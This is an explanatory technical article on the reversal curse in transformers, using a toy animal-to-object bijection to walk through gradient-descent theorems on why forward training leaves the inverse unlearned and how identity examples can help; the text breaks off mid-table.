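# Learning Inverses of Bijective Mappings and the Reversal Curse in Transformers

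## The question: does learning a mapping give access to its inverse?

A mapping assigns to each item of one set an item of another. A small code that pairs animals with household objects will serve as an example:

- fox → lamp
- owl → brick
- hen → spoon

If we call the mapping f, then f(fox) = lamp. Each animal has its own object and no object is left over, so f is a bijection, meaning that it pairs each item of one set with exactly one item of the other. Every bijection has an inverse, which takes f(x) back to x. Here the inverse takes lamp to fox, brick to owl and spoon to hen. If owl and hen both mapped to brick, f would have no inverse, because brick would have to map back to two animals.

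A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Suppose someone trains one to output f(x) when given x. The training data contain everything needed to work out x from f(x), but can the trained network do so? The forward direction, from A to B, is the one shown in training, and the reverse direction is from B to A.

Interest in the question grew after *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) reported that a language model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer with A when asked about B. For example, a model was trained on sentences that named a fictitious person and then the fictitious work that person had directed. It learned which work the person had directed, but could not name the director when given the work.

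Ordinary sentences are poorly suited to studying this question. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always produce a valid inverse. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the example of "John is tall", which a model should not turn into "tall is John". Many relations also have several right answers in one direction. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) allows for this by defining a relation as any set of pairs, so one parent may have three children. If K equally common inputs share an output, even a perfect model can give each input only probability 1/K when predicting it from the output. A bijection has one right answer in each direction, so ambiguity cannot cause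 a gap between the two.

### What a transformer learns from a pair

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token of the input into an embedding, a list of numbers that training can adjust, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, transform the vector at each position on its own. At the end the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

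p(y | x) = exp(l(y | x)) / Σᵥ exp(l(v | x))

Here x is the input so far, l(y | x) is the logit of token y, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) represents a fact as an input, made up of an entity and a relation, followed by a target. In the toy code, "fox" plus a forward-relation token has the target "lamp". The reverse question is "lamp" plus an inverse-relation token, with the target "fox".

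Gradient descent trains the network by changing its weights in small steps that lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. Suppose the three objects were the only possible outputs and the logits after "fox" were 4 for lamp and 1 for each of the others. Lamp would then get a probability of 0.91, and the loss would be about 0.09, compared with 1.10 if all three were equally probable.

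Language models train in the same way on running text, predicting each token from the tokens before it (next-token prediction). In the sentence "fox stands for lamp", the model has to predict "lamp" with "fox" in its input, but never the reverse.

A common picture of what such training leaves behind is a lookup table, in which a key goes in and a value comes out. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) summarises the research behind it: attention carries the subject of the question to the position where the model needs it, and feed-forward layers act as key-value memories that perform the lookup. In a simple mathematical version the memory is a matrix W, built from one key vector k and one value vector v per pair:

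W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ

If the keys are nearly orthogonal unit vectors, multiplying W by k₁ gives approximately v₁, because the dot products of k₁ with the other keys are close to zero. If k₁ represents "fox" as an input and v₁ raises the logit of "lamp", W has stored the first pair.

If the input is now "lamp", its input vector is a new one, and W returns almost zero if that vector is also nearly at right angles to all three keys. The matrix still contains the pairing of fox with lamp. If the value vectors also have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying v₁ by the transpose of W gives k₁. But the network's forward pass multiplies by W and never by its transpose, so a reverse answer needs a second entry, with lamp as the key and fox as the value.

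This is a simplification of a trained language model, though transformers can work this way. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes MLPs built to hold a given key-value mapping, which a slightly modified transformer then used for recall. The transformer scored above 99% on a measure meant to distinguish use of the MLP from memorisation in the attention weights. Experiments are still needed to determine how an ordinary model stores a particular fact and whether the two directions really occupy separate entries.

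### Inversion by scoring every candidate

The forward mapping fixes the inverse, and one can get the inverse out of a trained model with no further training. To decode "lamp", put the forward question for every animal and compare the probability of "lamp" each time. If the model has learned all three pairs as well as the first, that probability is 0.91 after fox and about 0.05 after owl or hen, so the answer is fox. The justification is Bayes' rule:

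p(a | b) = p(b | a) p(a) / p(b)

The term p(b) is the same for every candidate a. If all candidates are equally likely beforehand, p(a) is the same too, so the most probable a given b is the one with the highest p(b | a).

For a bijection, this always works once the model has learned the forward direction well enough to give every correct answer a probability above one half. Then b has a probability above one half after its own partner and below one half after any other item, because a different answer is correct there and takes more than half.

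This method has long been used in language processing, where it is called noisy channel modelling. *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) used it to classify texts with GPT-2, an early language model. It computed the probability of the text given each label, assumed that all labels were equally likely, and chose the label that gave the text the highest probability. The tasks had between 2 and 14 labels, so the extra work was small. But the method needs N forward queries for N candidates, which makes it slow for larger problems. *Language Models not just for Pre-training* (Bhosale, Yee and colleagues, 2020) explains that exact scoring in machine translation needs a separate computation for every token in the target vocabulary. Even a version that scored only a shortlist took 550 seconds on a test set, compared with 44 seconds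 for an ordinary translation model paired with a language model.

That shortlist came from a model that already translated in the desired direction. A model with the reversal curse can't produce such a shortlist because it lacks a rough guess at the reverse answer. The same problem arises when a language model reasons in text before it answers. According to *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), such a model can propose an entity and then check it, but it must propose the right entity before it can verify it, and its accuracy on a single attempt stays low.

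Multiple-choice questions give the model a shortlist, so it doesn't have to generate one itself. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), all but one of the language models tested did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer themselves. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts in the direct form and 74% in reverse. When the answer was among the options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of 13 models, and were easier for 9 of them. The paper concludes that the models have stored the association but fail to recall it. That is reasonable, but the models' huge training sets probably state some of the same facts in both orders, so the models may recognize the answers partly because they have seen the reverse statements.

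If a model has learned a bijection in the forward direction, its weights already contain the information needed to invert it. The harder question is whether the model, given b and the reverse relation, puts its highest probability on a in one pass, without a list of candidates or a search.

### Four tests that are easy to confuse

Experiments on inverses differ in what the model trains on before it gets the question. In terms of the toy code, there are four designs:

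| Test | What the model trains on | What it has to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Two-way training | Every pair in each direction | Either direction |
| 2. Forward-only training | fox → lamp, owl → brick, hen → spoon | lamp → ? |
| 3. Held-out pair test | The owl and hen pairs in both directions, but only fox → lamp for the third | lamp → ? |
| 4. Mapping in the prompt | Nothing about this code; the prompt states it | lamp → ? |

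Two-way training shows the model both directions, so it doesn't have to infer one from the other. Evidence on whether the inverse is harder to learn as a task in its own right comes from this setup. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025), for example, used 40,000 pairs of random eight-character strings, with the same prompt format and loss for both directions. A model that does well on this test has learned both mappings, but the result doesn't show whether learning one would have been enough to learn the other.

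Training a model only on the forward direction of a mapping, then testing it on the reverse, directly tests whether learning the mapping gives access to its inverse. Ma and colleagues define their problem this way and use the same setting for their proofs about gradient descent. Work on identity examples, which map an item to itself (fox → fox) and so add no reverse fact, also uses this setting. The same design suits a rule such as adding 14, where the model trains on x and x + 14 and is then given the sum and asked for x.

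However, the test is less suitable for a model that starts from random weights and trains only on forward pairs, because nothing in its training shows what the reverse relation means. In their proofs, Ma and colleagues assume that the vector for the reverse relation is the negative of the vector for the forward one. This assumption stands in for what earlier training on language would have taught. A pretrained language model already has some grasp of phrases like "the director of", so forward-only fine-tuning is a fairer test for it.

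The held-out pair test trains the model on other pairs in both directions, so that it can learn from the experiment's own data that the mapping is reversible. Zhu and colleagues analyse a version with n pairs, of which all but one appear in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used a larger version from earlier research, with 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with its reverse. Of the 40,000 short sequences this gives, they left out only the reverse forms of 200 facts. The model can learn from the other 39,800 that the relations are reversible, but to answer a held-out question it must apply this to a fact that appeared in training in only one direction. Studies of whether models learn an inversion rule use this design, as do probes of how models represent inferred inverses and comparisons of training objectives. The fine-tuning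 experiments of Berglund and colleagues on pretrained models partly fit this design, because they added other facts in both orders to help the models generalise.

When the mapping is in the prompt, reversal is usually easy, and an appendix to the same paper reports that GPT-3 models did it almost perfectly. The word "fox" is already in the input, and attention can copy it to the output. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, traced computations of this general kind in a small transformer with fixed weights, which composes functions over new symbol-to-colour mappings given in each prompt. However, *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer, which reads text from left to right, cannot undo a permutation given in its input under the standard set-up. Padding the input with extra "scratch" tokens makes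 it possible. For stored facts, the prompt test is mainly a control. A model that passes it can handle the reverse question, so if it fails on a fact from training, the failure must have another cause.

### Random pairings and rules

The toy code is an arbitrary bijection, a random pairing that a model can only memorise pair by pair. Knowing what owl and hen stand for doesn't help it work out what fox stands for, except by elimination. There are 10! = 3,628,800 bijections from a set of ten symbols onto itself, and Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used some of them in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, in experiments where small transformers compose invented functions. Because the mappings are invented, the experimenter knows exactly which pairs the model has trained on.

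A structured bijection follows a short rule, such as adding 14. The inverse of that rule, subtracting 14, is just as short. A model that has found the rule can apply it to numbers absent from its training data, whereas memorising pairs from a random code doesn't help with unseen inputs.

The same test can therefore mean different things for the two kinds of mapping. In a held-out pair test on adding 14, the model trains on some reverse examples, such as 34 → 20 and 51 → 37. From these it can learn to subtract 14 as a separate skill, and so answer the held-out reverse questions correctly without using the forward facts. With a random code, apart from elimination, the model can get lamp → fox only from the forward pair fox → lamp, so a correct answer is much better evidence that it has gained access to an inverse. The two kinds of mapping also differ under forward-only training. A pretrained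 model that has worked out "add 14" from examples may be able to undo it with arithmetic it learned elsewhere, but nothing it learned elsewhere would help it work out that lamp means fox.

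## Why gradient descent on one direction leaves the other untrained

When a model trains on fox → lamp, gradient descent adjusts the weights that turn "fox" into "lamp". Whether the model can then answer lamp → ? depends on how the same adjustment changes its response to the input "lamp". This is hard to work out in a network with many layers, but Zhu and colleagues studied two models small enough to solve on paper. In both, forward training has almost no effect on the model's answer to the reverse question.

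### A model with one weight matrix

The simpler model reads one token and predicts one token. Each token has a fixed embedding of d numbers, and training changes only the entries of a d × d matrix Θ. If x is the embedding of the input and y that of a candidate next token, the candidate's logit is

l(y | x) = xᵀΘy

and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Zhu and colleagues call this a bilinear model, because the logit is linear in x and also in y. It amounts to a one-layer transformer that reads a single token, so attention has nothing to choose between.

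The loss on a training pair is −log p(y | x). Its derivative with respect to Θ is −x(y − ȳ)ᵀ, where ȳ is the average embedding under the model's current prediction:

ȳ = Σᵥ p(v | x) v

A gradient step with learning rate η therefore changes the matrix as follows:

Θ ← Θ + η x(y − ȳ)ᵀ

The bracketed term is the prediction error. It shrinks to zero as p(y | x) approaches 1, so the steps get smaller as the model learns the pair.

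Training thus builds Θ from products of an input vector and an output vector, much like the lookup matrix W that stored the animal code. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) derives the same form for gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. When embeddings are nearly orthogonal, the weight matrix becomes a weighted sum of such products, one for each association. As with W, answering the reverse question requires the transpose. The reverse logit yᵀΘx equals xᵀΘᵀy, so it is guaranteed to match the forward logit xᵀΘy only if Θ is symmetric.

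### One training step by hand

Suppose there are four tokens, a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂, with one-hot embeddings, so each token's vector has a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. Then xᵀΘy is the entry of Θ in the row of the input x and the column of the candidate y. Training starts at Θ = 0, where every token has a probability of 0.25 after every input, and takes one gradient descent step with learning rate 1 on the pair a₁ → b₁.

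The average prediction ȳ is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and the target b₁ is (0, 0, 1, 0). Their difference goes into row a₁:

| Input | Logit of a₁ | Logit of a₂ | Logit of b₁ | Logit of b₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forward probability is now

p(b₁ | a₁) = e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25) ≈ 0.475

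A second step on the same pair raises p(b₁ | a₁) to about 0.65, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 1. The reverse probability, p(a₁ | b₁), is computed from row b₁, which is still all zeros, so it stays at 0.25 however long training lasts.

Adding the other pair in both directions doesn't train b₁ → a₁. Training on a₂ → b₂ changes row a₂, and training on b₂ → a₂ changes row b₂. Someone who knew that the code was one-to-one could find the partner of b₁ by elimination, because a₂ is already paired with b₂. The update doesn't perform this elimination, because row b₁ changes only when b₁ is an input, and b₁ appears in the forward data only as a target.

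Zhu and colleagues call this weight asymmetry. Training raises the weight from a₁ to b₁ without raising the weight from b₁ to a₁.

### When embeddings overlap

One-hot embeddings make the separation perfect. Real embeddings have far fewer dimensions than there are tokens in the vocabulary, so they must overlap, and a step on x → y then has some effect on the reverse logit. To find it, multiply the change in Θ by y on the left and x on the right:

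change in l(x | y) = yᵀ[η x(y − ȳ)ᵀ]x = η(x·y)((y − ȳ)·x)

The forward logit changes by η(x·x)((y − ȳ)·y), which is close to η early in training if the vectors have length one and the vocabulary is large. The change in the reverse logit contains two factors that are both small when x and y are nearly at right angles.

Suppose that in the four-token example a₁ and b₁ have an overlap of 0.1, while all other pairs of embeddings are still orthogonal. At the start ȳ·x is 0.275, 0.25 of which comes from the probability the model gives to a₁ itself. One step raises the forward logit by 0.725 and changes the reverse logit by 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.275) = −0.0175. So the overlap lowers p(a₁ | b₁) slightly, from 0.25 to about 0.245.

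When b₁ is the input, the logit that changes most is b₁'s own, which rises by 0.0725. The overlap makes b₁ slightly similar to a₁ as an input, so training the model to answer a₁ with b₁ also trains it slightly to answer b₁ with b₁. In the animal code, overlap between "fox" and "lamp" mostly teaches the model to follow "lamp" with "lamp".

In high dimensions, training on the forward direction barely changes the reverse logit. Zhu and colleagues draw each embedding coordinate at random from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, so two embeddings have a dot product of around ±1/√d. With 10,000 dimensions, that is ±0.01, and with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, ȳ·x starts at about 0.001. The reverse logit then moves by about a ten-thousandth of η, compared with about η for the forward logit.

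### Two theorems about the bilinear model

A single step is easy to bound, but training takes many steps on many pairs, and small overlaps might add up. The theorems rule this out for a held-out pair test. The test has a vocabulary of m tokens and n pairs, and y₁ → x₁ is the only direction missing from training. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. L(t) is the average training loss at time t, and L_rev(t) is the loss on the held-out question.

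Theorem 1 covers any ε and δ between 0 and 1. If d is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random embeddings, at every time t,

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

If ε is 0.01 and the training loss has fallen to a thousandth of its initial value, the reverse loss is still at least 93% of what it was. To halve the reverse loss, the training loss would have to shrink by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. The proof compares how fast the two losses fall. The training loss falls at least as fast as a constant divided by t. The reverse loss can change only through overlaps between the embedding of y₁ and those of tokens that do serve as inputs, so it falls no faster than a very small power of 1/t.

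Theorem 2 states this in absolute terms. For any low training loss c and any reverse loss C below log(m/2), if d is large enough, the reverse loss is still above C when the training loss first reaches c. A model with a loss of log(m/2) gives the right answer twice its chance probability. With m = 1,000 tokens, c = 0.01 and C = 6, for example, the model would fit the training pairs almost perfectly while giving the held-out answer a probability below 0.0025, compared with 0.001 by chance.

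How large is "large enough"? For Theorem 1 the requirement is

d ≥ 10⁶ n⁴ m² log⁴(2m) log(64m²n²/δ) / ε²

For the three pairs of the animal code, with ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to more than 100 trillion dimensions. Such a model is impractical to train, so the theorem is best read as a statement about the limit of many dimensions. The near-orthogonality behind it needs far fewer. By a lemma in the same paper, about 6,800 dimensions are enough to keep every overlap among 800 tokens below 0.2 with 95% probability, and doubling the number of tokens adds only about 550 dimensions. When Zhu and colleagues trained transformers whose embeddings had far fewer dimensions than there were tokens, most pairs of embeddings still ended up nearly orthogonal, and the reversal curse remained.

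The starting weights can be small random numbers, or they can come from earlier training as long as each new pair begins with a probability between 1/(2m) and 2/m in both directions. Zhu and colleagues take this to cover a pretrained model that already has the concept of reversal and then learns new facts. That reading is generous, because the bilinear model has no relation token and only one matrix, so it has nowhere to store a general rule about reversal. Even if Θ were perfectly symmetric after pretraining, the first step on x₁ → y₁ would add x₁(y₁ − ȳ)ᵀ without its transpose and break the symmetry.

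### The same result in a one-layer transformer

The second model takes an entity and a relation and predicts another entity, as in "fox → lamp" or "lamp ← fox", where each arrow is a single token. The relation token comes last in the input, so the model predicts from that position. In the version that Zhu and colleagues analyse, a token doesn't attend to itself, so the relation token can attend only to the entity. The entity therefore gets an attention weight of 1 regardless of the values of the attention parameters.

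They then merge the embeddings with the value and output weights into a single matrix Y, with one row and one column for each of the M tokens in the vocabulary. Y[fox, lamp] is the logit of "lamp" when the entity in the input is "fox". The probability of a third token x₃ after x₁ and x₂ is

p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) = exp(Y[x₁, x₃]) / Σᵥ exp(Y[x₁, v])

This is the one-hot bilinear model again, with Y in place of Θ. Training starts from Y = 0, where every token has probability 1/M, and goes through the examples one at a time. As before, some pairs appear in both directions and others in only one.

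Lemma 2 in the paper describes the matrix after t steps on N training sequences, once t is at least of the order of N ln M / η:

- For a training sequence, Y[x₁, x₃] has grown to at least the order of ln(Mηt/N).
- The other entries in row x₁ have become slightly negative, by about a factor of M less.
- For a held-out sequence, every entry in row x₁ is still exactly 0.

The growth is only logarithmic because the prediction error shrinks as the model improves. It is enough, though, for Theorem 3, which says that for some constant c > 0 the probability of the correct answer on a training sequence is at least

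1 − (M − 1)(Mηt/N)^(−c)

and so tends to 1, while the probability of the correct answer on a held-out sequence is at most 1/M. The proof in fact gives exactly 1/M. With a vocabulary of 800 tokens, a model that has learned "fox → lamp" almost perfectly gives "fox" a probability of 0.00125 after "lamp ←", the same as before training.

An appendix to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* gives a shorter argument for this result. When a model is trained to predict B from text that contains A but not B, the loss has zero derivative with respect to every weight that B uses as an input, because B isn't among the inputs. For two-token sequences under gradient flow, the reverse probability therefore stays at 1/M throughout training, with no condition on vocabulary size or learning rate.

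The two theorems of Zhu and colleagues rest on different simplifications:

| | Bilinear model | One-layer transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training sequence | Two single-token entities | Two single-token entities with a relation token between them |
| Embeddings | Random and fixed | Merged into the matrix Y, whose entries training changes directly |
| Starting point | Near-zero weights, or near-chance predictions on the new pairs | All weights zero |
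| Size condition | Very large d | M far above 100, learning rate below 1 but well above 1/M^0.99 |
| Reverse answer | Loss stays near its starting value | Probability stays at 1/M |

The exact figure of 1/M depends on the single-token assumption. If "lamp" consisted of two tokens, the first would be an input when the model predicted the second, so the first token's row would not stay at zero. The row for "lamp" also changes in running text, where "lamp" is an input for predicting the next word. But these gradient steps raise the logits of the words that actually follow and lower the rest, so they do not raise the logit of "fox".

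Attention also matters when a relation is longer than one token. If it takes two tokens, as "friend of" might, the last token can attend to either the entity or the first relation token. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training shifts attention towards distinctive tokens, here the entity, and away from tokens that occur in every sentence. They again obtain a bound of 1/M on the reverse answer by assuming that gradient descent acts directly on a matrix that combines attention with Y. This approximation is good only when very little attention stays on the shared token.

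A more serious limitation of the three-token case is that the right-hand side of the probability formula omits the relation token x₂, so this transformer makes identical predictions after "fox →" and "fox ←". It therefore can't learn that the two arrows are inverses from the pairs that appear in both directions, because it has no weights that could represent that fact. Theorem 3 shows only that storing one entry of a table doesn't fill in another. It doesn't establish whether gradient descent would find a reversal rule in a network that could represent one.

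### Chaining two facts fails too

The same reasoning applies to facts that follow from two others. Suppose another code pairs objects with colours, so that lamp → green. Zhu and colleagues prove that their one-layer transformer doesn't learn to go straight from fox to green when it learns fox → lamp and lamp → green, even if the training set states the direct link for other animals. The probabilities of the two trained steps tend to 1, but the probability of "green" after "fox" is at most 1/M. They call this the intransitivity of the weights.

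Here the result is worse than chance. When the model trains only on fox → lamp, row "lamp" stays at zero, but every entry in row "fox" except the one for "lamp" goes down. As the probability of "lamp" approaches 1, the probability of "green" approaches 0.

The missing relation token also causes a problem in this proof. For the animals with a direct link, the model trains on both "fox → lamp" and "fox leads to green". It can't tell the two relations apart, so the best it can do is give each answer a probability of one half. The theorem covers only the held-out animals, where this conflict doesn't arise.

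A model can work around intransitivity by writing out the intermediate step, which is called chain-of-thought. It produces "lamp" from "fox", then uses the row for "lamp" to produce "green". This doesn't help with the reverse question, because any chain from "lamp" back to "fox" has to start with the row for "lamp", and forward training has put nothing in that row that leads to "fox".

### Building the reverse direction in

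Since asymmetric weights cause the problem, one could try to make them symmetric. In the bilinear model, this means requiring Θ = Θᵀ, which forces l(x | y) to equal l(y | x). In the four-token example, replacing the first update with the average of itself and its transpose would raise the entries for a₁ → b₁ and b₁ → a₁ to 0.375 each. The forward probability would then rise from 0.25 to 0.36 and the reverse probability from 0.25 to 0.33, without any reverse training examples.

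A symmetric matrix suits an arbitrary bijection but not language. Zhu and colleagues object that a model trained with a symmetric loss function would also learn "tall is John" from "John is tall", and the same objection applies to a symmetric matrix. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) makes a similar observation about symmetric tables of word co-occurrence. Such a table records that "river", "flooded" and "bank" occur together, but can't distinguish "the river flooded the bank" from "the bank flooded the river".

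*The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) examined the query-key matrix, which determines how strongly one position attends to another. It found that this matrix is highly symmetric in models trained on context from both sides and strongly directional in models trained on next-token prediction, which fits the general idea that the training objective shapes the symmetry of the weights. However, in the one-layer transformer of Zhu and colleagues, the facts are in Y and the attention matrix has no effect on the answer, so making the query-key matrix symmetric would not change that model's reversal curse.

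A more selective remedy is to restrict the weights for a relation and its inverse, so that any increase in the probability of "A → B" also increases that of "B ← A" for all the entities the relation applies to. This constraint would apply to "is the parent of" but not to "is tall". In a table like Y, it would mean tying particular entries together. In a large language model, nobody knows which combinations of weights correspond to a given relation, and there are a great many relations. Zhu and colleagues consider it extremely hard to impose the constraint by hand even for one. The alternative is for the model to learn the constraint from examples, but ordinary training on the cross-entropy loss doesn't achieve that in the two models they analyse.

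### Learned embeddings and deeper networks

Both proofs require that training can change the forward and reverse weights independently. In the one-layer transformer, this independence comes from treating every entry of Y as a free parameter. In a real network, the entries aren't free because Y is a product of embeddings and weight matrices, so a change to the embedding of "fox" alters a whole row and a whole column. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this could link the two directions, but report that the link was weak in their experiments. Ma and colleagues drop part of the simplification by keeping the output and value matrices as separate factors.

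Suppose a model had no matrix between input and output, and its logit for v after u was just the dot product of two learned embeddings, Φ(u)·Φ(v). Learning fox → lamp would pull the two vectors together. Because a dot product is the same in either order, this would raise the logit of "fox" after "lamp" by as much as the logit of "lamp" after "fox". This depends on the model using the same embedding for a token as input and as output. With separate tables, training would align the input vector of "fox" with the output vector of "lamp", but the reverse question uses different vectors, the input vector of "lamp" and the output vector of "fox".

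There is evidence that transformers do store some facts in their embeddings. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to memorise the edges of graphs, including one in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central node. After training on single edges alone, the embedding of a path's last node was closer to the embedding of its first node than to those of other paths' first nodes, although the path's first and last nodes never appeared together in training. On small graphs, they could also fit the same data by freezing the embeddings and using a lookup matrix between them, so the models did not need to arrange their embeddings this way. In one small example, the lookup formed in two training steps and the geometric arrangement in about a hundred.

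The reversal curse persisted, although it ought to disappear if memory were purely geometric in this sense, at least with shared input and output embeddings. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found it important to train on every edge in both directions to avoid the curse when the graph was large, though this may be unnecessary for small graphs. They also regard the lookup picture as sufficient for unrelated facts, and an arbitrary bijection is a clear example of these. The bilinear model is therefore a better guide to random codes than to facts that form a connected structure.

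Depth also removes the separation, because a transformer with many layers has no row reserved for "lamp". The feed-forward weights that change when the model trains on fox → lamp also process "lamp" when it is the input, so the derivative for the reverse question needn't be zero. The proofs don't establish whether those shared changes would favour "fox" over the other animals, and Zhu and colleagues leave the theory of multi-layer networks and multi-token entities to future work. They also trained a 24-layer transformer, and its answers in the untrained direction were no better than chance.

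## How identity examples can make gradient descent store the inverse

Ma and colleagues prove that adding identity examples, such as fox → fox and lamp → lamp, to the forward pairs can lead a one-layer transformer to answer the reverse questions correctly without any reverse examples. This works even though the identity examples contain no information about which animal goes with which object. Zhu and colleagues proved that the reverse answer stays at chance in a transformer that merges two weight matrices into one. Ma and colleagues' transformer differs only in keeping those two matrices separate.

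### The origin of identity examples

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) introduced identity examples for a different problem, chaining two facts such as fox → lamp and lamp → green. Models usually fail at this, and *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggests this may be because the internal vector that makes a model output "lamp" is unsuitable as an input for looking up facts about the lamp.

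Lin and colleagues tested this in a small GPT-2 model. They took the model's internal vectors from just before it answered "lamp" and substituted them for the input "lamp" in the second question, but the model never gave the colour. Once they added lamp → lamp to the training data, the model could chain the facts. Several types of transformer then answered nearly all the unseen two-step questions when each starting item had one possible chain, though accuracy fell steadily as the number of chains per item rose to nine.

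Each linking item apparently needs its own identity example. When Lin and colleagues kept only some of the identity examples and hid or scrambled the rest, accuracy was close to the proportion they kept. The model doesn't seem to learn from these examples that input and output tokens in general stand for the same things.

### Why two matrices behave differently from one

In the transformer that Ma and colleagues analyse, the input is an entity s and a relation r, and attention gives each a fixed weight of one half. The vector of logits is

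½Ws + ½Wr, where W = W_O W_Vᵀ

Here W_V is the value matrix and W_O is the output matrix. If they are large enough, this version and one that merges them into a single matrix can represent the same functions, but gradient descent may reach different ones.

Gradient descent keeps changing the weights after the model has learned its training examples, because cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero and scaling up the weights can always lower it a little. The weights keep growing, so only their direction can settle. Many directions fit the data, and the tendency of gradient descent towards a particular kind is called its implicit bias. Here, it tends towards the direction of the smallest weights that give every training answer a margin of at least 1, where the margin is the answer's logit minus the logit of a competing answer.

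The measure of size depends on which weights gradient descent is changing. For a single matrix, it is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For two factors, W_O and W_V, it is half the sum of their squared Frobenius norms, ½(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²).

Ordinary numbers show the difference. To get a product of 4 from two factors, one can use 2 × 2, which costs ½(4 + 4) = 4, or 4 × 1, which costs ½(16 + 1) = 8.5. The cheapest way to make a product p always costs |p|. With matrices, the same holds for each singular value, which is the factor by which the matrix stretches vectors along one of its main directions. The cheapest pair of factors with product W therefore costs the sum of W's singular values, known as the nuclear norm:

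‖W‖∗ = σ₁ + σ₂ + …

A matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another has only one nonzero singular value, which gives it the lowest possible nuclear norm for its Frobenius norm. Training a matrix as a product of two factors favours a low nuclear norm, and so favours solutions in which different inputs share structure. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) derived this bias for a one-layer transformer in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, and Ma and colleagues build on their result.

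### When a reverse entry lowers the norm

A simplified case with one pair shows why identity examples matter. It leaves out the relation vectors and replaces the margin conditions with fixed entries. The columns of W stand for the inputs fox and lamp, and the rows stand for the outputs fox and lamp. The forward pair puts a 1 in the lower left, and the reverse answer would go in the upper right, marked x.

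With forward data only, the matrix is [[0, x], [1, 0]]. Its nuclear norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest at x = 0. Storing the reverse answer would increase the norm, and nothing in the data requires it.

The identity examples put a 1 in each of the other two corners, which gives [[1, x], [1, 1]]. For x between 0 and 1 the nuclear norm is now

√((1 − x)² + 4)

This is √5 ≈ 2.236 at x = 0, about 2.062 at x = 0.5 and 2 at x = 1. Filling in the reverse entry now gives a smaller value than leaving it empty, because at x = 1 the two rows are identical and the second singular value is zero. The Frobenius norm of the same matrix is √(3 + x²), which is still smallest at x = 0, so identity examples would not help the model with a single merged matrix.

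The full problem has N pairs, relation vectors and margin conditions, and Ma and colleagues solve it in two theorems.

- **Forward pairs only (Theorem 3.3).** When the model gets an object and the reverse relation, the correct animal has exactly the same logit as every other animal. The reverse margin is zero.
- **Forward pairs and identity examples (Theorem 3.4).** The correct animal has a higher logit than every other animal and every object. The reverse margin is positive.

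The first theorem confirms that the reversal curse isn't an artefact of merging the two matrices, since it also occurs with separate ones.

In the proof, the nuclear norm for N pairs is N − 1 times the norm of a 2 × 2 matrix like the simplified one, plus a term that depends on how the model separates animals from objects. With identity examples, this term grows with x, which keeps x below 1. For the three pairs of the animal code, minimising the whole expression gives x ≈ 0.44, so the model stores the inverse, but less strongly than the forward pairs.

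Both theorems assume that the minimisation problem has only one solution. They describe the outcome of training only if training finds that solution, which the theory of implicit bias doesn't guarantee. The theory establishes only that the weights approach a KKT point, which meets the first-order conditions for a minimum. In *Identity Bridge*, an earlier version of their paper, Lin, Chen and Xu acknowledged that such a point need not have the smallest nuclear norm, and relied on the close match between the solution and their trained weights.

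Ma and colleagues also tested their theorems by training the one-layer model on 10 pairs, starting from small random weights. With forward pairs alone, the mean reciprocal rank of the reverse answers stayed near its initial level for about 14,000 steps. With identity examples, the model got all 10 reverse answers right. In both cases, the trained weights matched the solution the theorem describes.

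### What the reverse relation's vector supplies

Forward pairs and identity examples never use the reverse relation, so the proofs assume that its vector is the negative of the forward relation's vector. Ma and colleagues set the identity relation's vector to zero, which is the sum of the forward and reverse vectors. Assuming that these two vectors are opposites may therefore give the model the inverse before training.

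The solution for the animal code makes it possible to check. The table gives the logits when the input is "lamp", leaving out the common factor of one half:

| | fox | owl, hen | lamp | brick, spoon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "lamp" with the identity relation | −0.02 | −0.46 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
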